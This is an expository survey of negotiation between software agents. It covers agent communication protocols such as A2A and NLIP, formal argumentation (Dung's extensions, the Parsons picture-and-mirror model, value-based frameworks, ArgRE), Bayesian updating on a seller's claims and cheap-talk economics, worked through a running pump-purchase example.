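He He, Derek Chen and colleagues presented an influential three-module design in *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (2018). Their agents bargain in English over goods from Craigslist, a website for classified advertisements. A *parser* maps each incoming sentence to a coarse act such as propose(price=50), a *manager* picks the next act based on the acts so far, and a *generator* turns that act into a sentence. The manager can learn from human dialogues or from trial and error, or it can follow hand-written rules. The team separated strategy from wording because earlier neural agents had learned the two together, which made their strategy hard to control.

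The acts are deliberately coarse, so they can leave out the reasons an arguing agent gives. One of the paper's examples of proposing 50 dollars is "The bike is brand new. Selling for just $50!", and the act includes the price but not the bike's condition. The seller's sentence about the pump would likewise be reduced to something like propose(price=760), and the buyer's manager would have no more information than a proposal-only agent. A finer set of acts could keep the certificate, but somebody would have to define those acts and build a parser that recognises them.

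In a *language-model agent*, a single large language model reads the conversation, decides what to do and writes the reply. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) had such agents play a game of hidden roles. Each agent ran on Llama 3.2 and received its role, the state of the game and a list of possible actions. It then wrote a short memory of recent events, some reasoning and an action. When an agent like this decides what to do, its input includes the seller's whole sentence, including the part about the certificate.

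The two designs differ most in what an engineer can check. With separate modules, the engineer can compare the recorded act with the sentence to see whether the parser made a mistake. Before the generator writes anything, a program can also stop the manager from offering more than the buyer's limit. It can then run the parser on the finished sentence to confirm that it states the right price.

With a single model, the engineer can inspect the conversation and the reply. If the agent turns down 760 euros, it may have misread the delivery time, doubted the certificate or bargained badly. The model can write out its reasoning, as the players in the game did, but that text may not accurately explain the decision.

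Stored beliefs are also harder to inspect. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, contrast language models with older knowledge-based systems, in which a new statement becomes an explicit entry that a developer can read and edit. A fact in a model's prompt affects the current session but does not change the trained network. So unless the designer adds a separate store, the claim about the coating exists only as a line in the transcript, with no number recording how strongly the buyer believes it.

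A designer can combine the two approaches by having the language model first fill in a table of acts, like the one above. A program then checks and stores the table, and the agent bases its decision on the stored version. Some checks are easy to program, such as whether every price in the table appears in the sentence. Checking whether "so" introduced a justification is much harder, and for that the designer still depends on the model or a person.

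### What a valid message leaves open

Companies and standards bodies have written many protocols for language-model agents in the past few years. In *Beyond Message Passing*, Yuan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 18 protocols and rated each as having explicit, partial or little to no support for each of nine features, three each for transport, message format and meaning. Thirteen had explicit support for basic transport, and most also did well on message formats.

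There was much less support for the three features that concern meaning: asking for clarification, keeping a shared context and verifying an interpretation. The Model Context Protocol, which connects language models to tools and data, had little or no support for any of them. The survey lists A2A, Agora and PXP among the few protocols with relatively explicit support. With other protocols, developers have to handle misunderstandings in their own prompts and code, so two companies may well do it in incompatible ways.

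These ratings are the researchers' judgements, based mostly on official specifications, and don't measure how often agents misunderstand each other. The sample is also rather mixed. CrowdES scored a cross on all nine features, which makes it an odd choice for a survey of communication protocols. Still, the main finding fits the specifications of two prominent protocols.

Google announced the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in April 2025 so that agents from different companies could find each other and delegate work. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) reports that the protocol's developers froze version 1.0 in March 2026 and that the project joined the Agentic AI Foundation in August. *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) reports that by November the stable version was 1.0.1 and version 1.1 was a release candidate.

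An A2A agent publishes a description of what it can do. When another agent sends it a message, it returns either a direct answer or a *task*, a unit of work with its own identifier and state. Each message includes the sender's role, "user" or "agent", and one or more parts, which can hold text, files or structured data. In docs.rs' *a2a_protocol_core 0.1.0*, a third-party implementation, messages also have identifiers and optional fields for metadata and extensions. None of these fields is specifically for stating the kind of act, such as an offer or a threat. Two companies could agree to put this in the metadata, but, as with reasons in a FIPA message, its meaning would lie outside the standard.

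The seller could therefore put its whole sentence into one text part and send a valid A2A message. Software that checks the format would not detect the offer, let alone the threat. The task's state is also ambiguous. If the buyer requested a quote, COMPLETED may mean only that the seller has finished preparing it, but a careless agent could conclude that the sale has gone through.

A2A gives agents a way to ask questions. If the seller's agent can't interpret an order, it can set the task to INPUT_REQUIRED, which pauses the work until the buyer supplies more information. The buyer can ask about the weekend in an ordinary message. But if the seller has already marked the quote as completed, the protocol doesn't allow further messages to that task, and the buyer must start a new one. A shared context identifier can link the two tasks.

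Researchers disagree about how significant this is. Yuan and colleagues give A2A a tick for clarification, using the example of an agent that is asked to book a flight to Springfield and asks which Springfield. Yet earlier in the same survey, they use the same request to show what current protocols lack, and write that A2A does not specify how agents should resolve an ambiguity. Fleming, Muscariello and colleagues (2025), in *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents*, maintain that no current protocol has a layer for agreeing on meaning. The tick seems to overstate what A2A provides, because A2A lets an agent pause and ask but leaves it entirely to the agent to notice that "four days" has two readings.

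In the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, an engineer at the data company Eon reports two other gaps: the protocol does not carry the identity of the person asking, or enough about an answer's origins for somebody else to check it. Because of the second gap, if the buyer's agent passed the claim about the coating to a colleague's agent, it would need its own way to add that the claim came from the seller and rested on certificate 212.

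The standards body Ecma International has produced a protocol specifically for ordinary language, the Natural Language Interaction Protocol (NLIP). Ecma International (2025) announced five standards and a technical report for it in December 2025. The documents approved in June 2026 included no revision of the core standard (Ecma International, 2026).

The core standard, Ecma International's *Natural Language Interaction Protocol (NLIP)* (2025), requires every agent to accept text in English. The seller's message would have "text" as its format, "English" as its subformat and the sentence as its content. An optional field gives the type of message, but the standard reserves only one value for it, "control", which is for matters such as configuration. The seller could enter "threat" in this field, but the message would still be classed as data, and its interpretation would be left to the receiver.

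**Sending values along with the text.** Both protocols also allow structured data, so the seller could send the price and delivery time as labelled values and use English only for its argument. The negotiation league in which agents may attach text to their offers works in much the same way. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) classified nine protocols and found that all the agent-to-agent ones among them support such mixed messages. Two of the nine also let agents negotiate message formats while they are running.

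With labelled values, the buyer no longer has to extract the price from a sentence, though it still has to interpret the reasons and the threat. But the labelled values and the text can now conflict, for example if the data field contains "4" and the text mentions "four working days", so the agents need a rule for which one counts.

Commercial systems can postpone this problem by moving the purchase to another protocol. *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) describes a restaurant's agent that collects price and delivery quotes from suppliers' agents over A2A. After it chooses a supplier, a separate protocol structures the checkout. If the checkout form includes the delivery date, a misunderstanding about it may come to light before anyone pays, but the form is unlikely to have a field for the suppliers' promises and threats.

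### How well models recognise acts and ambiguities

Milkowski and Weninger coded the dialogue of their agents by type of speech act, on a large scale. The agents played 1,100 text-based games of *Among Us*, in which most players try to finish tasks while hidden impostors try to eliminate them. In meetings, the players discuss whom to eject. The researchers used another language model, Gemini, to sort 34,882 utterances into five classical categories:

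- *directives*, which try to get the hearer to do something
- *representatives*, which present something as true
- *commissives*, which commit the speaker to a future action
- *expressives*, which express a state of mind
- *declarations*, which change a situation by being uttered, as when a referee calls a foul.

To choose a model for the job, they had Gemini, ChatGPT and two people label the same 50 utterances. The two people agreed with each other on 72% of them, and Gemini agreed with the people equally often. Gemini and ChatGPT agreed on 62%. Even with human-level agreement, Gemini and a person still disagree on more than a quarter of utterances, and 50 is a small sample.

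Gemini's labels also varied between runs. The researchers ran it three times on the full set, and all three labels matched for only 40.9% of utterances, while two of the three matched for another 58.8%. Milkowski and Weninger call this high overall consistency, but these figures are hard to reconcile with their main result that 98% of utterances were directives. If each run had labelled 98% as directives, all three would have agreed on at least 94% of the utterances, so at least one run must have produced a very different mix. The 98% may still be a fair summary of the final labels, but an agent that reads each message once can't count on getting the majority label.

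Part of the trouble probably comes from giving each utterance a single label. The seller's sentence about the pump contains a claim, an offer and a threat, so two careful readers could reasonably choose different labels. The categories are also too broad for bargaining. An offer to supply the pump and a threat to sell it elsewhere are both commissives, because both commit the speaker to a future action. A buyer's agent that stored only this label could not distinguish the offer from the threat.

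Fleming and colleagues measured a different skill, the handling of unclear requests. They used general-knowledge questions with several possible meanings, and flight bookings in which the customer had not settled on an airline. In the "guess" condition, the model answered at once. In the "choose" condition, it could decide to ask a question first. In the "schema" condition, the model checked the request against a machine-readable list of the details the task requires and, where relevant, their possible values. The software then asked about any detail the model had marked as ambiguous or missing. The percentages of correct results on the ambiguous requests were:

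| Requests and model | Guess | Choose | Schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Claude Sonnet | 35 | 44 | 52 |
| Questions, Gemma | 25 | 28 | 38 |
| Flights, Claude Sonnet | 0 | 67 | 72 |
| Flights, Gemma | 16 | 75 | 88 |

Asking for clarification helped in every case, but on the general-knowledge questions the models often failed to detect that they needed it. When Claude Sonnet could choose whether to ask, it averaged 1.10 calls per ambiguous question, which suggests that it asked only about one time in ten.

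In a further test, the researchers hid the schema's possible values from Claude Sonnet and kept everything else the same. Its score on a sample of the general-knowledge questions fell from 51% to 35%, barely better than guessing, but its score on the flights stayed at 72%. The values matter more for the questions because a model has to come up with both meanings of a question to detect that it is ambiguous, whereas it can detect that a customer hasn't named an airline without knowing which airlines exist. The seller's "four days" is like the ambiguous questions, because the seller did state a delivery time. A schema that listed calendar days and working days as possible units would make the buyer's agent more likely to ask which one the seller meant.

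These gains are probably larger than a negotiator could expect, because the clarifying questions were answered by a program that was always right, whereas a seller may prefer to stay vague. The researchers also ran each test only once. Neither this experiment nor the coding of the game measures how often a model overlooks an offer in a negotiation or records a commitment that nobody made.

Some designers keep ordinary language out of the messages between agents. *G2CP* (Ben Khaled and Monticolo, 2026) does this for industrial maintenance, where "the main pump" may fit several machines and "recent failures" has no definite time span. The agents share a *knowledge graph*, a database of items and the links between them. An agent sends an instruction to start from one identified part and follow a named type of link, for example to its repair procedure. On 500 synthetic scenarios and 21 real maintenance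 cases, this raised the accuracy of completed tasks by 34% over free text and cut the amount of text the agents exchanged by 73%.

This works because all the agents belong to one system and consult the same graph. A factory and an outside supplier would first have to build a shared graph and agree on its contents, including whether pump 40 has a coating. The language also has only seven performatives, and none of them expresses a threat or a promise.

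## Accepting an assertion by weighing reasons for and against it

The buyer's agent has recorded that the seller claims pump 40 is coated and cites certificate 212 as its reason. It must now decide whether to accept the claim. In one method, which researchers have developed since the 1990s, the agent gathers the arguments for and against the claim and works out which of them withstand the counterarguments. It considers only these arguments, not whether the seller has a motive to lie.

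### Two ways to attack an argument

Written out in full, the seller's argument is:

(a) Certificate 212 covers pump 40, and every pump it covers has a coated housing. So pump 40 has a coated housing.

To *rebut* an argument is to argue for the opposite of its conclusion. A photograph of pump 40 with a bare metal housing would give the buyer a rebuttal. To *undercut* an argument is to argue against part of its support. The buyer finds an objection of this kind when it reads the certificate:

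(b) Certificate 212 names an older model, and the laboratory has not changed it since. So the certificate does not cover pump 40.

Unlike the photograph, (b) leaves open whether the housing has a coating.

The seller then undercuts (b):

(c) The laboratory has published a notice that it reissued certificate 212 for the current model. So it has changed the certificate.

Some philosophers use "undercut" only for an objection to the step from the reasons to the conclusion. In the negotiation models described here, the term has the wider sense.

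### Which arguments survive

People can see without any theory that (c) rescues (a), but a program needs a definition. Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, ignores what the arguments say and keeps only a set of arguments and a list of which ones attack which. Three definitions follow:

- A set of arguments is *conflict-free* if no member attacks a member.
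- An argument is *acceptable* with respect to a set S if, for every argument that attacks it, some member of S attacks the attacker. The set then defends the argument.
- A set is *admissible* if it is conflict-free and every member is acceptable with respect to the set.

An *extension* is a set of arguments that an agent can accept together. The most cautious one is the *grounded extension*. Let F(S) be the set of all arguments that are acceptable with respect to S. The agent finds the grounded extension by starting with the empty set, ∅, and applying F repeatedly until the result stops changing.

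The first application always produces the arguments that nothing attacks, because an empty set cannot defend anything. With (a) and (b) alone, the computation is

F(∅) = {b}
F({b}) = {b}

Nothing attacks (b), so it enters at the first step. It attacks (a), which has no defender, so (b) stands and (a) falls. Adding (c) gives

F(∅) = {c}
F({c}) = {a, c}
F({a, c}) = {a, c}

Now (c) enters first and defends (a) by attacking (b). The return of an argument whose attacker has fallen is called *reinstatement*.

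Dung sums up the principle with an old saying, "The one who has the last word laughs best". In his example, two people whose countries are at war argue about who is blocking peace talks. The first blames the other's government for refusing to recognise his own. The second points out that the refusal is mutual. The first replies that the second's government is a terrorist government, which would justify refusing to recognise it. If the exchange stops there, the first speaker wins. Anyone who doubts that the charge of terrorism is true, or that the laboratory's notice about the pump is genuine, has to raise that doubt as a further argument, because the framework does not test either claim.

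The result also depends on how the agent encodes each message. Suppose the buyer's parser shortens (c) to "the certificate covers pump 40". This contradicts the conclusion of (b), so (b) and (c) attack each other. Every argument then has an attacker, so F(∅) is empty and the buyer accepts none of them.

For such cases Dung also defines *preferred extensions*, which are admissible sets not contained in any larger admissible set. Here there are two, {b} and {a, c}. A bold agent could accept any argument in at least one preferred extension. A careful agent could accept only the arguments in all of them, so here it would again accept nothing.

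### The cost of computing acceptance

The grounded extension is easy to compute. Every round except the last adds at least one argument, so the number of rounds cannot exceed the number of arguments by more than one. Preferred extensions can require a search through many possible sets, and 30 arguments already have more than a billion subsets. The worst-case difficulty depends on what the agent wants to know:

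| Question about an argument | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Is it in the grounded extension? | Polynomial time |
| Is it in at least one preferred extension? | NP-complete |
| Is it in every preferred extension? | Π₂ᵖ-complete |

No known method solves every NP-complete problem quickly, and computer scientists think Π₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder still. But Dung proved that if there is no endless chain of attacks, the framework has exactly one preferred extension, which is also the grounded one. A finite set of arguments meets this condition when its attacks form no cycle. The original (a), (b) and (c) have no such cycle, so the easy method answers all three questions.

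The agent also has to construct the arguments, which can take longer than judging them. In *Agents that Reason and Negotiate by Arguing* (1998), Parsons, Sierra and Jennings relate the time this takes to the logic the agent uses. In full first-order logic, a search for an argument may run forever if none exists. In propositional logic the search always ends, but it involves an NP-complete problem. If the agent uses only rules of the form "if these facts hold, so does that one", the time grows only in proportion to the number of propositions. Looking for an undercutter takes longer than looking for a rebuttal, because the agent may have to try to refute every step of the argument.

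### The picture and the mirror

Parsons and colleagues built a model of negotiation on this kind of reasoning and illustrated it with two home-improvement agents, called here the picture agent and the mirror agent. The picture agent wants to hang a picture. It has the picture, a hammer, a screw and a screwdriver, and it believes the mirror agent has a nail. It knows that hanging a picture takes a hammer and a nail, and that a mirror can be hung with a screw and a screwdriver. The mirror agent wants to hang a mirror. It has the mirror and the nail, but the only way it knows to hang a mirror requires a hammer and a nail.

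Both agents plan by a simple rule. If an agent intends something and knows only one way to achieve it, the agent also intends whatever that way requires. The picture agent therefore reasons as follows:

1. It intends to be able to hang the picture.
2. The only way it knows requires a nail, so it intends to have a nail.
3. The mirror agent has a nail, and an agent that receives a thing becomes its owner. So the picture agent intends the mirror agent to give it the nail.

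It then asks for the nail and sends this reasoning as its argument. The message includes the rules of inference as well as the premises, because the other agent may use different rules and be unable to reconstruct the steps.

The mirror agent can refuse in two ways. It can rebut the request if giving up the nail conflicts with its own aims. Or it can undercut the request by attacking one of the steps, for instance because the picture agent has made a wrong assumption about what it believes or wants. In the example, it rebuts. It intends to hang the mirror, the only way it knows requires the nail, and an agent that gives a thing away no longer has it. So it intends not to give the nail away, and it sends this argument back. (The mirror agent's listed possessions don't include a hammer, so its own plan would have stalled as well, but neither agent brings this up.)

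The picture agent looks for another way to hang the mirror. It doesn't need the screw and screwdriver for its own plan, and agents in this model give away things they don't intend to use when asked. So it argues that the mirror agent can ask for both, hang the mirror with them, and do without the nail. The mirror agent finds no objection. It hands over the nail and asks for the screw and screwdriver, and both agents reach their goals.

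An agent that could only make proposals could have offered the same swap, but the mirror agent would have had no reason to accept, because it didn't know that a screw could hold a mirror.

Parsons and colleagues count a disagreement between two agents as an attack only when their intentions are opposed or when one intends to change the other's mind. Opposite beliefs alone do not create a conflict. In their example, Simon believes that God does not exist and Kate intends him to believe that God does. The seller's claim about the pump likewise conflicts with the buyer's doubts only because the seller wants the buyer to believe it.

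### Classes of arguments

To decide how strongly to object to a proposal, each agent sorts arguments into five classes:

| Class | Arguments in the class | Response to a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | All that the agent can construct | Look for a completely new proposal |
| A2 | Those that do not contradict themselves | Look for another way to reach the same aim |
| A3 | Those that the agent cannot rebut | Look for another way to reach the same aim |
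| A4 | Those that the agent cannot undercut | Accept |
| A5 | Those that rest on logic alone | Accept |

Each class contains all the classes below it in the table, and the response depends on the highest-numbered class the argument belongs to. An argument in A4 also has no rebuttals, because the definition of undercutting covers attacks on any step, including the last.

The picture agent initially puts its request in class A4. After the mirror agent objects, the two agents' arguments rebut each other, so both drop to A2 and the classes cannot rank one above the other. Parsons and colleagues expect the mirror agent to prefer its own argument "by some utility analysis", which they do not specify. So when the agents' interests conflict, the model relies on the kind of calculation that a proposal-only agent already makes.

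The logician Henry Prakken found the model very interesting but objected, in his lecture slides *A Model of Negotiation as Argumentation* (1998), that it does not capture reinstatement. In the pump example, (b) undercuts (a) without rebutting it, so the buyer puts (a) in A3. When (c) arrives, the buyer can still construct (b), so (a) stays in A3, whereas Dung's method reinstates (a).

The picture agent's request does return to A4 at the end of the story, but in a different way. The mirror agent has learned a second way to hang a mirror, so the planning rule for a single method no longer applies and the agent can no longer construct its objection. The buyer could likewise remove (b) by deleting its belief that the laboratory had left the certificate unchanged. But to do that, it would already have to have decided that (c) was right, which is the decision the classes were supposed to help it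 make.

Prakken also suggests that the model may need to represent an actual dialogue, with moves such as conceding and denying. Each agent classifies arguments privately, so the two have no shared record of what they have settled. With a move for conceding, the buyer could grant that the certificate is genuine and dispute only which product model it covers.

### Accepting whatever one cannot refute

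In the model of Parsons and colleagues, an agent accepts a proposal unless it can construct an argument against it. This is useful because every refusal comes with a reason that the other side can try to answer, as the picture agent did.

The weakness of this method is that an agent most readily accepts assertions about the subjects it knows least about. The mirror agent has no information about screws, so it cannot object to claims about them. It also follows a rule called "Trust", which makes an agent adopt any belief another agent reports. If the wall is too soft for screws, the mirror agent will have given away its nail and gained nothing.

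The same standard would work badly for the pump buyer. Suppose its credence of 0.2 rests only on the fact that few pumps of this type have a coating. Arguments in the model are deductions, and the buyer can't deduce from this fact that this particular pump lacks a coating. It therefore has no argument against the claim, and under the rule it must accept a claim it considers 80% likely to be false.

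Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud (2002), in *An analysis of formal inter-agent dialogues*, distinguish three standards of acceptance:

- A *credulous* agent accepts any claim that has an argument behind it.
- A *cautious* agent accepts a claim unless it can construct a stronger argument for the opposite.
- A *sceptical* agent accepts a claim only if the argument for it is acceptable, in a sense close to Dung's.

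If all the arguments are equally strong, the three standards lead to these decisions about the coating:

| What the buyer has heard | Credulous | Cautious | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim without a reason | Does not accept | Accepts | Does not accept |
| (a) | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| (a) and (b) | Accepts | Accepts | Does not accept |
| (a), (b) and (c) | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |

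The cautious standard is closest to the rule in the picture example. Despite its name, it is the only standard that lets the buyer accept a claim without any reason for it. A buyer who uses it also ignores (b), which is not an argument for a bare housing. Only the sceptical buyer responds to the discovery.

Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud proved that a sceptical agent would accept exactly the same claims if it also demanded an acceptable argument for every premise, then for every premise of those arguments, and so on. But a sceptical agent considers only objections that it can construct or that somebody else raises. The sceptical buyer therefore still accepts (a) if it doesn't read the certificate closely enough to think of (b) and nobody else raises it.

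### Stronger and weaker premises

In the approaches described so far, every attack succeeds, however weak its basis. In *Modelling dialogues using argumentation*, Amgoud, Maudet and Parsons let an agent sort its beliefs into layers, with the most strongly held in layer 1. An argument is as strong as its weakest premise, and it can withstand a weaker undercutter.

In their example, with the letters changed, an agent has these beliefs:

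- Layer 1: not p
- Layer 2: p, and if p then q
- Layer 3: not q

The agent's beliefs contradict each other, and the method has to handle this. The weakest belief is "not q", and Layer 2 contains a stronger argument against it, from p to q. The agent still accepts "not q", because "not p" is stronger than that argument and defeats it.

The pump buyer might use layer 1 for what it reads in the laboratory's own register, layer 2 for documents the seller supplies, and layer 3 for the seller's unsupported word. Suppose that (a) depends on the seller's copy of the certificate, (b) on the register, and (c) only on the seller's word that the laboratory has published a notice. Then (c) is too weak to defeat (b), and (b) defeats (a), even though the seller argued last. If the buyer finds the notice in the register, (c) becomes as strong as (b). An attack by an equally strong argument succeeds, so (c)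 defeats (b) and (a) is reinstated.

An agent can check a single claim without computing every acceptable argument. Amgoud and colleagues describe a game that the agent plays against itself. One side presents the argument for the claim and later arguments that defend it, and the other side presents counterarguments. The first side must answer every counterargument, but it needs only one good answer to each. Amgoud and colleagues proved that the first side can win exactly when the argument for the claim is acceptable. For the pump, the game may last only three moves: the certificate, the objection about the older model, and the notice.

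Judging an argument by its weakest premise is simple but crude. An argument with ten premises from layer 2 counts as no weaker than an argument with one, although it has more premises that could be false. The agents must also agree on the layers, and a seller is unlikely to agree that its own claims belong in the bottom one. Amgoud and Parsons later listed the assumption that all agents have the same preferences as an important limitation of this research, including their own.

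### Facts and choices

Trevor Bench-Capon's value-based framework, from the early 2000s, allows different audiences to accept different arguments. Each argument promotes a value, such as safety or economy, and each audience ranks the values in its own way. An attack succeeds unless the audience ranks the value promoted by the attacked argument above the value promoted by the attacking one.

Suppose two managers at the factory disagree about whether to buy the pump. One argues for buying it because delivery in four days will keep the production line running. The other argues for waiting because 760 euros is too much. The two arguments attack each other, so Dung's grounded extension contains neither. If the factory's owner ranks continuity above economy, the attack from the argument for waiting fails and the owner accepts the argument for buying. An owner with the opposite ranking would accept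 the argument for waiting, and the two owners could agree on all the facts without either being mistaken.

Agents should not have the same freedom when deciding whether the housing has a coating. A buyer that accepted (a) because it wanted a quick purchase would be thinking wishfully, since its wishes have no effect on the housing. Two agents with the same evidence should apply a common standard to a factual question and reach the same answer, but they may reasonably differ on what to do because they want different things.

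The picture-hanging model applies the same rule to questions of fact and questions of choice. Whether a screw will hold a mirror is a question of fact, so the mirror agent should have asked for evidence. Who should get the nail depends on what each agent wants, so "some utility analysis" is a reasonable way to decide.

Many disputed statements combine a question of fact with a judgment about what is acceptable. If a seller claims that a pump is safe enough for a factory, test results can show how often such pumps fail, but the buyer has to decide what failure rate it will tolerate. An agent can separate these parts and apply a different standard to each.

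### Computing acceptance for language-model agents

*ArgRE* (Cheng, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses Dung's method to settle disputes among five language-model agents that write the requirements for a new software system. Each agent represents one concern: safety, efficiency, energy use, security and privacy, or ethics and regulation. The agents draft requirements separately, then negotiate in pairs for up to three rounds. Afterward, a language model extracts proposals, critiques and refinements from the record, and a conventional program computes which of them to accept.

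Three rules determine the attacks. A critique attacks the proposal it objects to. A refinement (a revised proposal) attacks both the version it replaces and the critique it answers. The system can also use a language model to look for conflicts between separate negotiations, but it adds an attack only if the model's confidence is at least 0.85. In the main experiments, no such attack reached this threshold.

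One of their examples concerns a self-driving car that has to combine readings from several sensors:

| Argument | Attacks |
|---|---|
| 1. The safety agent proposes to allow 500 milliseconds | None |
| 2. The efficiency agent objects that only 30 are available | 1 |
| 3. The safety agent proposes a fast check within 30 milliseconds and a slow one, up to 500, for unusual cases | 1, 2 |
| 4. The efficiency agent demands that the slow check run separately, with a fallback | 3 |
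| 5. The safety agent revises the design accordingly | 3, 4 |
| 6. The efficiency agent agrees | 2 |

No argument attacks 5 or 6, so both enter the grounded extension, and they defeat 2, 3 and 4. But 2 and 3 were the only attackers of 1, the original 500-millisecond proposal, so the computation also reinstates that proposal, which both agents had abandoned.

Cheng and colleagues defend accepting argument 1 on the grounds that it preserves the original intention, and a later stage merges it with argument 5. But the caption to their diagram lists only 5 and 6 as accepted. The problem seems to be that the system treats a revision as an attack. When a third draft replaces the second, the first does not come back into force, but under Dung's definition the third draft's attack on the second can make the first acceptable again. If each new version also attacked all earlier versions, argument 1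 would not be accepted.

Cheng and colleagues ran the system on five software projects, three times each, using GPT-4o mini. They compared it with a version in which a language model merged the requirements by priority, without computing extensions. The accepted requirements satisfied 84.7% of the applicable regulatory clauses with the argumentation step and 98.2% without it, although the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers attribute the lower figure mainly to stricter acceptance. If an intermediate draft satisfied a clause but the final draft did not repeat it, the clause went unmet. The argumentation step also raised the average running time from 55 to 140 seconds, mostly because of the language-model calls to extract arguments and attacks. Computing the extensions took less than a second.

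The argumentation step mainly helped to explain decisions. Three raters scored how well the output justified each of 21 requirements, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 4.32 with the step and 3.07 without it. But the raters saw a diagram of attacks and a written trace when the step was included, and only the final list of requirements when it wasn't. So the comparison mostly shows that an explanation is better than none, not that the decisions were better. The raters agreed only weakly, scoring 0.33 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. On average, the system could reconstruct a complete history for only 40.9% of the requirements it accepted.

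In these runs the attacks never formed a cycle, so by Dung's theorem the grounded and preferred extensions were identical. The researchers then added a round in which agents from different pairs criticised each other's accepted proposals, which produced mutual attacks. The grounded extension now contained 9.6 arguments on average, and the preferred extension that the system selected contained 13.4. Regulatory coverage was 78.3% with the grounded extension and 86.2% with the preferred one.

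In the driving project, for example, the fast sensor check conflicted with a limit on power use. The grounded extension excluded both, so a person had to resolve the conflict. The system chose between preferred extensions using weights that put safety first, so it kept the fast check. This is a choice between values, like the factory owner's choice between continuity and economy.

The program computes the extensions exactly, but it relies on the language model to identify the arguments correctly and doesn't judge whether a critique has merit. If the efficiency agent had been wrong about the 30 milliseconds and nobody had replied, its critique would still have defeated the proposal. An engineer who spots such a mistake can delete the attack and have the program recompute the result in under a second, though Cheng and colleagues have not yet tested how well people do this.

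## Believing a speaker who has a stake in the outcome

The pump buyer may find no flaw in the seller's argument and still have good reason to doubt it. The seller supplied the certificate, told the buyer which pump it covers, and earns money if the buyer believes this. Even a valid deduction guarantees only that the conclusion is at least as probable as all the premises being true together. If the buyer gives each of two independent premises a probability of 0.7, that guaranteed minimum is only 0.49.

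The buyer therefore has to estimate how likely the seller would be to send the same message if the housing had no coating. The buyer can account for this estimate with probability theory, but not with methods that only compare arguments with each other.

### Updating a credence

*Bayes' rule* gives the credence an agent should have in a claim C after it receives a message E:

P(C | E) = P(C) × P(E | C) / [P(C) × P(E | C) + P(not C) × P(E | not C)]

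P(E | C) is the probability that the seller would send the message if the claim is true, and P(E | not C) is the probability that it would send it if the claim is false. Suppose the buyer thinks that a seller would claim a coating with probability 0.9 if the pump has one and 0.6 if it doesn't. Starting from 0.2, an unsupported claim raises the buyer's credence to

0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.18 / 0.66 = 0.27

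The claim has little effect because most sellers would make it anyway. A certificate is harder to produce without a coated pump, although a seller might forge one or present one for another model. With plausible numbers for each case, and a starting credence of 0.2 each time, the results are:

| What the buyer observes | Probability if coated | Probability if uncoated | New credence |
|---|---|---|---|
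| A claim without evidence | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.27 |
| A certificate | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| No certificate, though the buyer could expect one | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The buyer shouldn't update on the claim and then again on the certificate. Doing both would take its credence to 0.86. A seller that shows a certificate will almost always make the claim as well, so the claim adds almost nothing to what the buyer learns from the certificate.

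Before asking for a certificate, the buyer expects to see one with probability 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.2. Its credence will rise to 0.80 if it sees one and fall to 0.05 if it doesn't. Weighted by probability, these average 0.2, the credence it started with. The average equals the starting credence whatever the numbers are, so an agent violates Bayes' rule if it makes the common mistake of becoming more confident when it sees a certificate but no less confident when the seller fails to produce one.

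One could object that the buyer made up these probabilities. The most important is the 0.05 for a misleading certificate. If the true figure is 0.15, the certificate raises the buyer's credence only to 0.57. Economists have studied what determines such probabilities when the speaker has something to gain.

### When talk is free

*Cheap talk* is communication that has no direct effect on the speaker's payoff and that the listener can't verify. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed a well-informed sender and a receiver whose action affects both. They found that in equilibrium the sender reports only the range in which its observation lies.

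Suppose a factory needs a pump for a load between 0 and 100 litres a minute, all values equally likely, and only the supplier's engineer knows the load. The buyer wants a capacity equal to the load. The engineer earns more on larger pumps and would prefer 10 litres a minute more than the load. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between the capacity it wants and the capacity the buyer orders. If the buyer believed exact figures, the engineer would add 10 to the true load every time, so the buyer can't believe exact figures.

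The buyer can still learn something from two vague reports. "Low" means a load below 30 and "high" means one above 30, and the buyer orders the midpoint of the reported range, 15 or 65. An engineer who measures exactly 30 would like a capacity of 40, which is 25 away from both orders. With a smaller load the engineer prefers to report "low", and with a larger one "high", so the engineer never gains by lying. If the engineer wanted only 5 extra litres, three ranges would be possible. If the engineer wanted 25 or more, the buyer could learn nothing from any report. This fits Sobel and Crawford's general result that communication is more informative when the two sides' preferences are closer.

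The seller of pump 40 is in a worse position than the engineer because it wants the buyer to believe the pump has the coating whether or not it does. *Cheap Talk with Transparent and Monotone Motives* (Jung and Kim, 2024) shows that a seller who always wants the buyer to buy more cannot convey any information to a completely uninformed buyer. The seller of pump 40 would be equally likely to claim the coating with or without it, so the buyer's credence would stay at 0.2.

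A seller with several things to say may do better. The seller will always send whichever message earns it the most, so its messages can inform the buyer only if they are equally profitable. For example, a seller that earns the same profit on two pumps can credibly say which one resists salt water better. Lipnowski and Ravid (2020), in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, found that a sender whose preferences do not depend on the facts gains credibility by degrading self-serving information. It might, for instance, make its most favourable message less profitable by making it vague enough to cover some bad cases too.

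The buyer can also check the seller's message against its own information. In Jung and Kim's model, the buyer ignores any message far above what its own information suggests, and even slight information can then be enough to make the seller reveal everything. This result requires the seller to have constant absolute risk aversion, meaning that its dislike of a given gamble doesn't depend on its wealth, and the result fails if the buyer knows too much. A designer can hardly count on these conditions, but asking the seller about something the buyer partly knows is still an easy precaution.

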